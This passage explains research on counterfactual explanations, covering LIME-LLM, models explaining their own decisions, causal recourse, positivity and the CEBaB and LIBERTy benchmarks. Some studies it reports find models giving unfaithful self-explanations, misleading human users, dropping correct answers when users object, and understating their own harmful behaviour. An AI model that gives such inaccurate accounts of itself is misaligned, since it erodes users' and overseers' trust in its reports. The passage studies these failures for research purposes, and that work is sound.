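McAleese and Keane define a plausible alternative as one within the distribution of the classifier's training inputs, but they measure plausibility with GPT-2, which measures fluency instead. A well-written paragraph about a tax return is fluent, but a classifier trained only on film reviews was trained on no labelled example like it. Ross and colleagues make a similar inference for MiCE. They compare how well T5 predicts the words of each text before and after editing, find almost no difference, and conclude that the edits stay within the distribution of the original data. The comparison supports a claim about fluency, but they assume that fluent edits also stay within that distribution.

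Three collections of text affect the result, and only one links texts to the labels that the classifier learned. The first is the classifier's pretraining corpus, from which it learned general patterns of language. BERT's developers named their sources, English Wikipedia and a collection of books, but many developers of newer models disclose much less. Pretraining helps the classifier relate "tedious" to "dull", but the corpus has no sentiment labels.

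The fine-tuning set is the collection of labelled texts used to train the classifier on its task. Coverage for a learning claim depends mainly on this set. Whoever trained the classifier can normally inspect the set, and anyone can inspect public sets such as IMDb. An outsider explaining a company's private classifier usually can't see the data it was fine-tuned on.

A generator's training data influence the kinds of edits it writes. Wu and colleagues list the datasets behind Polyjuice, and the developers of OLMo 2 published its training data, but OpenAI has not published GPT-4's. Even a fully public corpus would show only what the generator was trained on, not what the classifier was trained on. MiCE is an exception because its editor was trained on the same reviews used to fine-tune the classifier, so it tends to insert words that occurred with the target label in those reviews.

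The combination of words can still be new. "A dull film with one good scene. 8/10." is fluent, and the fine-tuning set may contain thousands of reviews with "dull" and thousands with "8/10", but none with both, just as the bank had borrowers with an income of 80 and others with a debt of 12, but none with both. An engineer with access to the set can look up the nearest reviews with a positive label and read them to check whether they express a similar opinion, since their embeddings may be close only because the films have similar subjects. She can also count how often "8/10" came with a positive label. A high count would support the claim that the classifier learned to use ratings, even if no review resembles the whole alternative.

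Feature-importance methods have started to rely on fluent rewrites too. The widely used LIME deletes random words and fits a linear model to the classifier's predictions. Deletion produces broken text, so *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) has a language model fill the gaps instead. For each of 20 versions of a text, the program chooses which words to replace, and the language model must leave the rest unchanged. Half of the replacements are meant to preserve the predicted label and half to change it. Keeping the other words fixed makes the effect of each replacement easier to isolate than in a free paraphrase.

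Mihaila and colleagues describe the resulting texts as "on-manifold", meaning that they lie where natural data lie, but they again infer this from the texts' fluency. Another weakness is that the linear model records only whether a word was kept or replaced, so changing "dull" to "slow" counts the same as changing it to "brilliant". The importance of "dull" therefore depends on both the classifier and the language model's choice of replacements.

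### When the edit misses the cue

Mihaila and colleagues judged their explanations by comparing them with words people had highlighted as important. On film reviews, a highlighted word outranked an unhighlighted one 68% of the time with LIME-LLM and 51% with LIME. Switching the language model from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-4.1 lowered LIME-LLM's figure to 58%, even though the classifier stayed the same. Agreement with people is also the wrong standard if the classifier uses a cue that people ignore. Most people would highlight "dull" in the example review, so a correct explanation that pointed to "3/10" would score badly.

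A language model has the same bias when it writes counterfactuals, because it has learned from other sources what makes a review negative. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with a classifier trained on reversed labels, so that it labelled most good reviews negative and most bad ones positive. It classified only 17% of normally labelled reviews correctly. Such a classifier would probably label the example review positive, so the language model would have to write praise to change the label to negative.

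The language models rarely managed this, even though the prompts used the reversed labels. With CGG, Llama 3.1's flip rate was 28%, compared with 94% for the ordinary classifier, and GPT-4o-mini's was 38%, compared with 97%. CGV did better, at 76% and 79%, because it could discard failed edits. The reversed classifier was also a simpler type of model, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. Still, the size of the drop suggests that the high flip rates on ordinary classifiers come partly from the classifier and the language model treating the same kinds of reviews as good.

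Testing every edit on the classifier does not remove this problem. The edit "A brilliant film with one good scene. 8/10." is valid, but most readers would conclude that "brilliant" made the difference. MiCE's edits start from the classifier's gradients. On 76 reviews that people had also rewritten, MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that the people had changed. The people were trying to reverse the meaning of the review, while MiCE only had to reverse the classifier's answer.

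An engineer can separate the cues by changing them one at a time. If the classifier labels "A dull film with one good scene. 8/10." positive and "A brilliant film with one good scene. 3/10." negative, the rating determined the label for this review.

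## Asking a language model to explain its own answer

A language model can also write alternative inputs to explain its own answers. Suppose a chatbot has estimated that a person earns less than $50,000 a year. The user can ask it what would have to be different for its answer to be "above $50,000". The reply is a self-generated counterfactual, an alternative input written by the model whose answer it is meant to explain. Anyone with access to the chatbot can get one without a search program or a second model.

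A test of such an explanation has three steps:

1. The tester gives the model the original input and records its answer.
2. The tester asks the model to change the input so that its answer would have been the target.
3. The tester starts a new conversation, enters only the changed input with the original question, and compares the answer with the target.

The third step needs a fresh context because a language model's output depends on everything earlier in the conversation. In the old conversation, that includes the first answer and the model's own statement that the change would reverse it, and either could influence the second answer. The tester would then learn how the model treats the alternative after discussing it, but the explanation is about how the model would have answered if it had received the alternative in the first place. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't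 Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, call this independence essential and credit the point to Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*

### Valid or close, but rarely both

The three steps show whether an alternative is valid. Showing whether it is minimal is much harder, because the tester has to know the nearest valid alternative, and nobody can search all possible texts for it. Mayne and colleagues avoided this problem by using three tables small enough to ask a model about every possible case. The income table combines 80 ages with 24 levels of education, for a total of 1,920 people. The second table has 1,600 houses, which the models priced above or below $1.5 million, and the third has 1,936 patients, whom the models judged to have heart disease or not.

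The researchers put each case into words and recorded the model's answer to it in a fresh context. They could then look up the model's answer to any alternative it later proposed, and find the case with the target answer that was nearest to the original. The model didn't have to be right about real incomes, because the explanations were about its own answers.

They measured how far a valid alternative overshoots with the excess distance:

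excess distance = d(x, x') − d(x, nearest valid alternative)

Here d is the Gower distance, so a value of 1 is the distance from one extreme of the table to the other.

In an invented example of the distance measure, a 24-year-old with a high-school diploma gets the answer "below $50,000", and the nearest case with the answer "above" is a 24-year-old with a bachelor's degree. Ages in the table span 79 years and education spans 23 steps. A bachelor's degree is five steps above a high-school diploma, so the distance is (0/79 + 5/23) / 2 = 0.11.

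The first prompt asks only for a revision that would change the answer. Suppose the model proposes a 40-year-old with a bachelor's degree. The lookup table gives "above", so the alternative is valid, but its distance is (16/79 + 5/23) / 2 = 0.21 and the excess distance is 0.10. A reader might conclude that the person's age mattered, although the degree alone would have been enough.

The second prompt asks for the smallest revision that would change the answer, and explains how to calculate the distance. The model now proposes a 24-year-old who spent a few years at college without getting a degree. The distance is only 0.07, but the table gives "below" for this person, so the explanation is false. The user can't tell this from reading it.

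The real results followed this pattern. The table shows OpenAI's o3, the most capable of the seven models by the researchers' account, and the average validity for all seven:

| Data | Request | o3: valid | o3: excess distance | Seven models: valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Any change | 100% | 0.16 | 97% |
| Income | Smallest change | 50% | 0.02 | 36% |
| House prices | Any change | 100% | 0.42 | 96% |
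| House prices | Smallest change | 40% | 0.01 | 20% |
| Heart disease | Any change | 100% | 0.50 | 98% |
| Heart disease | Smallest change | 32% | 0.02 | 27% |

The low excess distances in the "smallest change" rows make the models look better than they are, because the average includes only valid alternatives, and a tiny edit is valid mainly when the original case was already near the decision boundary. The models found a nearest valid alternative in 2.9% of cases with the first prompt and 14.9% with the second. Gemma 2 had the highest rate on any table, 31.5% on incomes.

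With the first prompt, the models often proposed extreme changes. To move a house above $1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest house in the table in 46% of cases, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. That alternative is valid for almost any cheaper house, so it explains very little about why the model gave this particular house a low price.

These tests check only the claim about the model's output. The tables contain every combination of values, including a 17-year-old with a doctorate, so even the nearest valid alternative may describe a person who doesn't exist. The models also had no labelled training set for these tasks, so a tester couldn't search one for similar cases.

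### Possible causes of the failures

An unstable decision boundary doesn't seem to explain most of the invalid alternatives. Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways and ran Llama 3.3 on all of them, with some randomness in its answers. The answers varied only in a narrow band, and 91.4% of the invalid alternatives stayed invalid under every wording. The trade-off between validity and closeness also remained when they reworded the request for an explanation and when they used three other distance measures.

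Another possibility is that the models can't work out which alternative is closer. The researchers gave them a house and four others, and asked which of the four was closest to the first. The four models without extended reasoning were right in 58% to 72% of trials, compared with 25% for guessing, so arithmetic may have held them back. The three reasoning models scored between 98.7% and 100%, but they had the same trouble producing alternatives that were both valid and close.

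The remaining possible cause is a failure of self-prediction, which means predicting one's own answer to an input before being given that input. In 30 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 70B, the researchers found no explicit attempt at it. The model reasoned about what makes houses expensive in general, not about how it would price them itself. The researchers then gave it a six-step plan with instructions to propose at least five candidates, predict its own answer to each, and adjust them accordingly. In one trace, the model started with a 10,000-square-foot house, proposed cutting it to 9,500, and predicted that its answer would fall below $1.5 million. Across the whole table, the plan raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the excess distance rose from 0.025 to 0.033. The researchers noticed that the predictions were often wrong, but didn't measure how often.

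Mayne and colleagues suggest that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would say in a separate conversation. Pretraining rewards it for predicting text about the world, and later training rewards it for good answers. Their experiments didn't vary the training, so this remains a hypothesis. Whatever the cause, a user who needs a reliable explanation can find the nearest alternative by running the model on all 1,920 possible cases, which requires no self-prediction.

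### The effect of model size

Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and the quality of its explanations. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, found a strong link between a model's size and the quality of its explanations. They tested ten open models from the LLaMA 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether film reviews were positive and whether one text implied another, then tried to reverse their own answers with minimal edits to the text. On average, each doubling in size raised the share of edits that reversed the answer by 12 percentage points.

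The researchers also compared several prompts. The plain prompt asks for the edit directly, while the rationale prompt, like FIZLE's guided one, asks for the decisive words first:

| Model (parameters) | Reviews: plain | Reviews: rationale | Inference: plain | Inference: rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (1 billion) | 3% | 4% | 22% | 11% |
| LLaMA (8 billion) | 80% | 94% | 65% | 64% |
| LLaMA (70 billion) | 82% | 89% | 87% | 87% |
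| Qwen (1.5 billion) | 17% | 12% | 53% | 55% |
| Qwen (7 billion) | 65% | 81% | 80% | 85% |
| Qwen (32 billion) | 92% | 82% | 95% | 90% |
| Qwen (72 billion) | 94% | 83% | 94% | 92% |

Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that the rationale prompt makes explanations look better to people but less faithful, meaning less likely to reverse the model's answer. They base the first claim on how well the edits matched words that annotators had marked as evidence, not on people's opinions of the explanations. The rationale prompt's edits matched those words best in 15 of 20 settings. The second claim holds mainly for the larger Qwen models. Compared with the plain prompt, the rationale prompt led to a smaller share of reversed answers in nine settings and a larger share in eleven. Compared with a third prompt, which keeps the original question and answer in the conversation while the model writes its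 edit, it led to a smaller share in 13 settings. Sensible-looking explanations are therefore not a good reason for an engineer to choose a prompt.

The two studies reach different conclusions about capability partly because they tested different models. Most of the improvement that Kalyvas and colleagues measured was among small models. Qwen gained almost nothing between 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. With the plain prompt, LLaMA gained only 2.5 points on reviews between 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, when at the average rate of improvement it would have gained more than 35. The open models that Mayne and colleagues tested all had at least 27 billion parameters, which is roughly the size at which the gains level off.

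The film-review task also requires less knowledge of the model's own decision boundary than the income task does. Swapping "dull" for "brilliant" would reverse most classifiers' answers, so success depends mainly on understanding reviews. In the income table, the boundary could be at almost any age for a given level of education, so general knowledge isn't enough to locate it.

The studies also measure minimality differently. Kalyvas and colleagues report how much of the original text survives, but they don't know the smallest edit that would have been sufficient. An edit that changes three words can score well even if changing one would have been enough, so their results can't show the overshooting that Mayne and colleagues found.

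Neither study includes the strongest models of late 2026, and no test of self-generated counterfactuals on those models seems to have been published. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It asked 20 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to explain refusals made under written rules, such as those for public housing. An explanation passed if changing the facts it cited, other than what the person was asking for, could reverse the refusal. When several rules applied, explanations from the five commercial models passed 92% to 99% of the time. Their average fell to 84% when there were four or more independent reasons for the refusal.

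In that test, though, the models could read the rules. When Arunkumar V withheld the rules from Gemma 4 31B, the strongest open model in the study, its pass rate fell from 97% to 58%. A model explaining its own answer has no written rules to consult, so the high scores are weak evidence that newer models can find their own decision boundaries.

### Using an explanation to predict the model

An explanation that fails the strict test of validity and minimality might still teach people something about the model. Researchers measure this as counterfactual simulatability, which is how much an explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to changed inputs. A person sees a question and the model's answer, then predicts the model's answer to a related question, once without the explanation and once with it.

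Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, express the benefit as a share of the possible improvement:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 80% of the time without an explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%. The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of questions about subjects such as heart disease and staff turnover. For six of the seven subjects, they took the changed questions from real rows of data that differed from the original in at most two features, because invented changes can produce cases that make no medical sense. Gains ranged from 11% to 37%. They rose with model size among the Qwen models but showed no clear trend among the commercial ones.

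Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve despite that principle.

The observers in that study were other language models, and people seem to benefit far less. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% with explanations, a gain of about 14 correct predictions out of 700 that could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. One participant correctly predicted an answer about police officers,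 then changed the prediction after reading an explanation that compared postal workers with people in more dangerous jobs.

Language models that did the same task gained about 15 or 30 points on average, depending on the model's strength. On the questions that people also answered, the models agreed with people only about 60% of the time, so they are a poor substitute for human readers.

Both studies used ordinary written reasons, so they don't show how well people would do with self-generated counterfactuals. A valid counterfactual at least gives the reader a second input with a known answer. How much that helps depends on how close the second input is to the decision boundary. Someone who learns that the model would price the largest house in the table above $1.5 million can't predict much about its answer for a medium-sized house.

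### Whether a model has special knowledge of itself

Mayne, Kang and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The original explanations produced gains 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some access to their own workings that outsiders lack, although part of the advantage may come from a model seeing its own reasoning trace.

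Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found that models had no advantage in predicting how often they themselves would behave in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. They tested nine models, three of them both with and without extended reasoning, and measured the correlation between predicted and actual rates, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. When models saw the exact test questions, their predictions about themselves correlated with their behaviour at 0.24. Their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" correlated slightly better with that behaviour, at 0.28, and the average of other models' predictions about themselves reached 0.35.

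Frontier models' predictions about themselves were not detectably better. The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was that they predicted harmful behaviour would be rarer. This suggests that much of what a model writes about itself is a general description of AI assistants. That is compatible with a small advantage in explaining a single answer, which is a different task from predicting a rate over many situations.

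### Training a model to predict itself

If the lack of reward is the cause, training that rewards self-prediction should help. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built data for such training by running experiments on models. In one, Gemma 3 was given a short piece of code and answered in 26 of 30 attempts that the function call randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the actual range is 2 to 11. After an automated investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the original names were misleading it.

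The researchers turned such experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether a given edit would change the model's behaviour, and trained two Qwen models to answer them. Both improved substantially, including on conversations from a new source and on a separate test of predicting whether removing a hint would change their answer. The researchers also trained them to write free-form explanations, which on new cases helped weak observers but misled strong ones with specific claims that were often false.

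The improvement doesn't require any special access to the model's workings. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about themselves and about each other, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Apparently, any similar model could learn the same facts from the training data. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a conflicting earlier result from Binder and colleagues, in which models trained to predict themselves did better than other models trained to predict them. However, Karvonen and colleagues cite Binder and colleagues' work as finding no privileged access.

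Another approach trains a model by rewarding reasoning that lets a second model predict the first one's answers to changed questions. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tried it with planted cues, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. Training raised a score for detecting the cue's influence from the reasoning by 35 points, but it raised prediction accuracy on more general changes to the question by only 2 points. Larger models were no more faithful than smaller ones before training, but they gained more from it.

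Training a model to predict its own behaviour can also change that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models improved at the kind of prediction they had practised, but they also began to behave differently, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before training.

These results fit the idea, also proposed by Blandfort and Pawar, that ordinary training rewards self-prediction too little for models to learn it. The results don't establish this, because almost any skill improves with direct practice. None of these experiments ran a closer test, which would reward a model for alternatives that are both valid and minimal, then check it on a table it had not seen in training.

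## When a changed prediction does not change the outcome

Suppose a model predicts a low income for a 22-year-old with a high-school diploma and four years of full-time work. A search that changes one feature returns the same person with a master's degree. This alternative is valid because it flips the prediction, but someone who has worked full-time since leaving school hasn't had time to earn the degree. If she started studying now, she would finish several years older and with a different work history, and the model uses both features.

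Changing one feature can change others, which can cancel the benefit of an action. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) describes a team that wants a higher yield from its rice paddy. An explanation might recommend a site at higher altitude, assuming everything else stays the same. But if the temperature drops by 1°C for every 100 metres, the prediction for the new site's actual conditions may be no better than for the old site.

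### Three steps of a causal counterfactual

A causal graph shows which variables affect which, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. A structural causal model adds an equation that computes each variable from its direct causes and a background term U, which stands for everything the model leaves out.

Karimi and colleagues give an example with three variables: salary, bank balance and a loan decision. People in this example save 30% of their salary:

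salary = U₁

balance = 0.3 × salary + U₂

approve if salary + 5 × balance > 225,000

An applicant has a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000. Her total is 200,000, so the model refuses her. With the other feature fixed, she would need either $25,000 more salary or $5,000 more in the bank. To find out what would happen if her salary rose to $85,000, we can use three steps from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

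1. Infer the background from the facts. U₁ is 75,000, and U₂ is 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500. She has $2,500 more than the savings rule alone would give her.
2. Intervene. Replace the first equation with salary = 85,000 and leave the others alone.
3. Recompute everything that depends on salary. Her balance becomes 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000, and her total is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000.

She is now exactly on the decision boundary, so a slightly larger raise would get her the loan. With her balance fixed at $25,000, the same raise would bring her total to only 210,000.

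An intervention affects only what comes after it in the causal graph. If someone borrows $5,000 from their family, their bank balance rises but their salary stays the same.

### Advice based on actions

Causal recourse searches for the cheapest action instead of the nearest alternative:

minimise cost(a) over all allowed actions a, subject to f(x after a) = target

In the example, Karimi and colleagues divide each change by the range of the feature. The ordinary search recommends $5,000 more in the bank, while the causal search recommends $10,000 more salary, which is about half as large a change on this scale. The higher salary also adds $3,000 to the applicant's savings, so the second option puts her further from her original figures overall. The causal search counts only the change she makes herself and assumes the extra savings take no effort, which she may dispute.

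The causal search also allows for features that people can change only indirectly. An applicant can't set her own credit score, but it may rise when she saves more. A rule that holds the credit score constant would leave out this effect.

On a German credit dataset, a model classified a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months as a risky customer. The nearest alternative that changed the prediction was the same man six years older. Under the causal search, he would instead wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the loan to 22 months. This option required 42% less effort. For 50 such applicants, following the nearest alternative required on average 39% more effort than following the causal search with one type of classifier, and 65% more with another.

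These savings depend on the causal model being right. Karimi and colleagues chose the graph themselves, fitted its equations by linear regression, and then used the same model to calculate each action's outcome. If the model is correct, the causal search can't do worse than the ordinary advice, because that advice is one of the actions it considers. The experiment therefore shows how large the savings could be if the model is correct, but doesn't test whether real applicants would achieve them.

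### Acceptance without improvement

Causal recourse is still designed only to change the model's prediction. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish acceptance, where the prediction changes, from improvement, where the predicted outcome itself changes. Their example is a hospital that uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid. A visitor who takes cough drops may get in, but she is just as infectious as before, because suppressing symptoms doesn't remove the infection that causes them, whereas vaccination acts on a cause of infection.

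The improvement-focused method looks for the easiest action that makes a good outcome likely enough, whatever the model currently predicts. The researchers tested it on simulated people, whose true outcomes they could compute. In one simulation, a model predicted programming skill from education, experience and activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. The ordinary and causal searches recommended only changes to the GitHub profile, such as adding more commits (saved changes to code), and almost nobody became more skilled. The improvement-focused method recommended getting a degree or gaining more experience, which did improve people's skill.

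In another simulation, every feature was a cause of the outcome, so nobody could change the prediction by altering one of the outcome's effects. Even there, the ordinary and causal searches led to a good outcome only about half the time. Both look for the smallest change that raises the predicted probability above 50%, so they tend to stop just past that threshold.

König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, measured how much less reliably a feature predicts an outcome once people have changed it on purpose. In one of their simulations, people who had followed advice to change an effect of the outcome were 70 to 100 percentage points less likely to have a good outcome than people who already had the same features. In nearly every simulation, people who had followed advice to change only its causes were as likely to have a good outcome as people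 who already had the same features.

Improving the actual outcome can take far more effort than changing the prediction. An applicant who only wants the job may prefer making extra commits to earning a degree. The 2022 paper argues that an employer who promises to accept such changes is making "a binding commitment to misclassification", but concedes that fooling a model may be justified if the model's task is morally questionable. Recommending improvements in practice also requires knowing what causes the outcome, and a bank that can predict default very well may still not know why people default.

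### A second classifier as a check

Even if every changed feature is a cause of the outcome, the classifier may be wrong about the new case, as it is with adversarial examples. Friedbaum, Adiga and Tandon (2024), in *Trustworthy Actionable Perturbations*, try to catch such errors with a second classifier, the verifier. They train it on pairs of training cases to estimate the probability that both belong to the same class.

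The original classifier M implies an estimate of the same probability. Suppose it gives the applicant a 0.1 chance of being a good risk and the alternative a 0.9 chance. The probability that both are in the same class is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. If the verifier V says 0.25, the two roughly agree. If it says 0.75, the original classifier has probably been fooled. The program rejects an alternative if the gap is too large:

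gap = |V(x, x') − Σ M_i(x) · M_i(x')|

Friedbaum and colleagues set the limit so that the verifier would wrongly reject about 10% of real pairs from different classes. Their own search, TAP, minimises a cost meant to reflect real effort, such as years of study, plus the distance from a target probability. They compared it with Wachter's method, DiCE and an adversarial attack. The table shows the share of people whom each method brought close enough to the target, at the highest cost they report, before and after the verifier's rejections:

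| Data | TAP | Wachter's method | DiCE | Adversarial attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 81% → 67% | 78% → 45% | 78% → 59% | 7.5% → 0% |
| Passing the bar exam | 100% → 100% | 99% → 95% | 100% → 98% | 99% → 0% |
| Diabetes | 98% → 62% | 64% → 35% | 71% → 47% | 0% → 0% |
| German credit | 100% → 85% | 81% → 58% | 77% → 58% | 31% → 0% |

The standard for "close enough" is generous. The income target is a 90% chance of a high income, but under the formula a predicted chance of about 50% counts as a success.

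The verifier rejected every successful attack, which is good evidence that it detects this kind of attack. It also rejected at least a third of each search method's successes on the diabetes data, far more than the intended 10%. Some of the rejected alternatives may have been sound, because the verifier learned from pairs of real cases and may be unreliable on artificial ones.

Nobody in these experiments acted on the advice, so the figures after verification measure agreement between two classifiers, not real outcomes. Both classifiers learned from the same records and can share the same mistake about causes. On the credit data, closing empty bank accounts was free and brought 73% of applicants close enough to the target, and 58% also passed the verifier. But people without such accounts may repay more often for some other reason. If so, closing an account would not change a borrower's risk,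 even if both classifiers were right about everyone in the data. Friedbaum and colleagues treat causation as a separate problem and suggest handling it by restricting which features may change.

### Positivity

To estimate an effect from records, an analyst compares cases that are alike except for the feature in question. Positivity is the condition that such comparisons exist: every kind of case must have some chance of appearing with each value compared. In symbols, for a feature C and any combination z of the other features that occurs in the population:

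P(C = c | other features = z) > 0 for every value c being compared

Suppose we have 100 restaurant reviews, with these average ratings out of five stars:

| | Good service | Bad service |
|---|---|---|
| Good food | 45 reviews, 4.6 stars | 5 reviews, 3.6 stars |
| Bad food | 50 reviews, 2.6 stars | 0 reviews |

If we ignore chance variation and assume the restaurants don't differ in any other way that matters, better food adds 2.0 stars when service is good, and better service adds 1.0 when food is good. The second figure depends on only five reviews. We can't estimate the effect of service when the food is bad, or the effect of food when the service is bad, because the data has no ratings for bad food with bad service.

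The missing rating makes the average effect of service much more uncertain than the average effect of food. The rating must be between 1 and 5 stars. Only five reviews have bad service, so the average effect of food over all 100 reviews must be between 1.83 and 2.03 stars. But half the reviews have bad food, so the average effect of service could be anywhere from −0.7 to 1.3 stars, and we can't tell whether better service raises ratings on average.

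A fitted model will still predict a rating for bad food with bad service. A model that adds separate effects for food and service predicts 4.6 − 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.6 stars. This assumes that bad service lowers the rating by the same amount whether the food is good or bad. If the effects multiply instead, the prediction is 2.0 stars. If the rating depends only on the worse of the two, the prediction is 2.6 stars, and better service does not raise the rating when the food is bad. All three models fit the 100 reviews equally well. A neural network could learn any of them, so its prediction depends on its design and training, as with other predictions far from the data.

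A cell can be empty by chance even when positivity holds. If 3% of all reviews described both bad food and bad service, about one in twenty samples of 100 reviews would contain none, and collecting more reviews would fill the cell. But if restaurants with both faults close before anyone reviews them, positivity fails and the cell will stay empty however many reviews are collected.

Causal recourse needs a similar condition. One guarantee in König and colleagues' 2022 paper assumes that a person's features after the action still fall within the range where the training data could contain cases. A correct causal graph can show that the applicant's savings will rise with her salary, but it doesn't provide repayment records for people with the resulting salary and savings.

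### Reviews edited by people

One way to fill a gap in the data is to have someone write the missing review. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) took 2,299 real restaurant reviews and paid people to rewrite them as if one aspect of the visit (food, service, ambiance or noise) had been different. Each aspect could be positive, negative or not mentioned. For example, a writer might turn a rude waiter into a friendly one and change nothing else. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five people then labelled the aspects of each text, and five gave it an overall star rating. For 99% of the edits, a majority agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

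To measure how an aspect affects a model, the researchers run the model on both versions of a review and subtract one output from the other. The table compares the average change in the human ratings with the average change in BERT's predictions when an aspect goes from negative to positive:

| Aspect | Human ratings | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.84 stars | +1.90 stars |
| Service | +0.98 | +1.42 |
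| Ambiance | +0.93 | +1.27 |
| Noise | +0.72 | +0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the effects on BERT and on people well aligned. That is fair for food and noise, but service affects BERT about 45% more strongly than it affects people.

They also used the pairs to test methods that estimate such effects without seeing the edited text. The simplest method finds another real review with the desired combination of aspects and compares the model's outputs for the two reviews. It matched or beat nearly all the more elaborate methods, but it depends on positivity because it needs such a review to exist.

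The writers edited one aspect of each review and kept everything else constant, but a diner whose waiter had been friendly might also have enjoyed the room more. The pairs are therefore good for measuring how a model responds to what a review says about service, but they are weaker evidence of how the whole review would have changed if the visit had been better.

### Texts from a known causal model

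Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) avoid this limitation in *LIBERTy* by generating the texts from structural causal models that they wrote themselves. Their three datasets are interviews with nurses about workplace violence, descriptions of symptoms, and personal statements from job applicants. For each text, a program draws values for at least eight concepts, such as age and education, and gives them to GPT-4o along with an invented persona and a story template. GPT-4o then writes the text with its randomness switched off.

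To create a counterfactual, the program follows Pearl's three steps. It keeps the background terms, the persona and the template fixed, changes one concept, recomputes the concepts that depend on it, and has GPT-4o write the text again. For example, changing an applicant's gender may also change the applicant's education and work experience, because gender affects them in the equations.

Toker and colleagues used about 3,200 such pairs to test eight explanation methods on five models. They measured the error in each estimated effect, and how often a method correctly ordered the effects of two changes:

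| Method | Error (0 is perfect) | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar text, judged by a network trained on the task | 0.34 | 74% |
| Most similar text, judged by predicted concepts | 0.44 | 69% |
| Text with the same predicted concepts (the CEBaB baseline) | 0.45 | 69% |
| Counterfactual written by a language model | 0.55 | 49% |

The language model's counterfactuals did worst of these four, and ranked effects about as well as guessing would. Earlier researchers, however, had found that language models beat matching on the restaurant reviews. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating human edits, which were the standard of comparison there. In the new test, a counterfactual has to follow equations that the language model was not given. Matching has an advantage because it retrieves texts that the same equations produced.

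The pairs also show how strongly each model reacts to a concept. In the nurse interviews, changing gender has a true effect of 1.27 on the outcome, measured as the total change in the class probabilities. A small Qwen model trained on the data reacted by 1.31, and GPT-4o, which was not trained on it, by only 0.59. Toker and colleagues think developers trained GPT-4o to react less to demographic details. But a mismatch is to be expected because GPT-4o had no chance to learn the invented equations, and it reacted to race more strongly than any other model in the same interviews. The causal graphs are also invented, though plausible, so a method that does well here has recovered effects in an artificial world.

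### When an auditor needs no causal model

Wachter and colleagues saw an advantage in the fact that their explanations need no knowledge of causes in the world. This view is reasonable for someone auditing only the model. To find out whether a lender's model uses the field for race, an auditor can change that field alone and run the model. The result is a true claim about the model's output even if no person could have that combination of values.

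König and colleagues accept explanations that change the prediction but not the outcome for people who want to contest a decision. If a model denies someone entry to an event partly because of their country of origin, they recommend also telling the person that a different country of origin would have lowered their predicted Covid risk.

The reply covers how the model responds to its inputs, but some audit questions are broader. In the job-application dataset, gender affects an applicant's quality only through other concepts, such as education and work experience. A model that had learned this perfectly would ignore a change to gender alone. An auditor could correctly report that the model treats applications that differ only in gender the same, but couldn't conclude that a rejected woman would also have been rejected if she had been a man, because her education and experience might then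 have been different. Determining whether she would have been rejected requires a causal model and, as Sullivan and Kasirzadeh point out, a choice of which alternative worlds to consider when changing a social category such as gender.

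## Whether an explanation survives retraining

Suppose the bank tells the loan applicant that its model would have approved her if her income had been slightly over 10,000 higher. She finds a better job and applies again two years later, with figures that match the alternative the bank described. The bank still refuses her, because it has since retrained its model and the new decision boundary is slightly further from her original figures.

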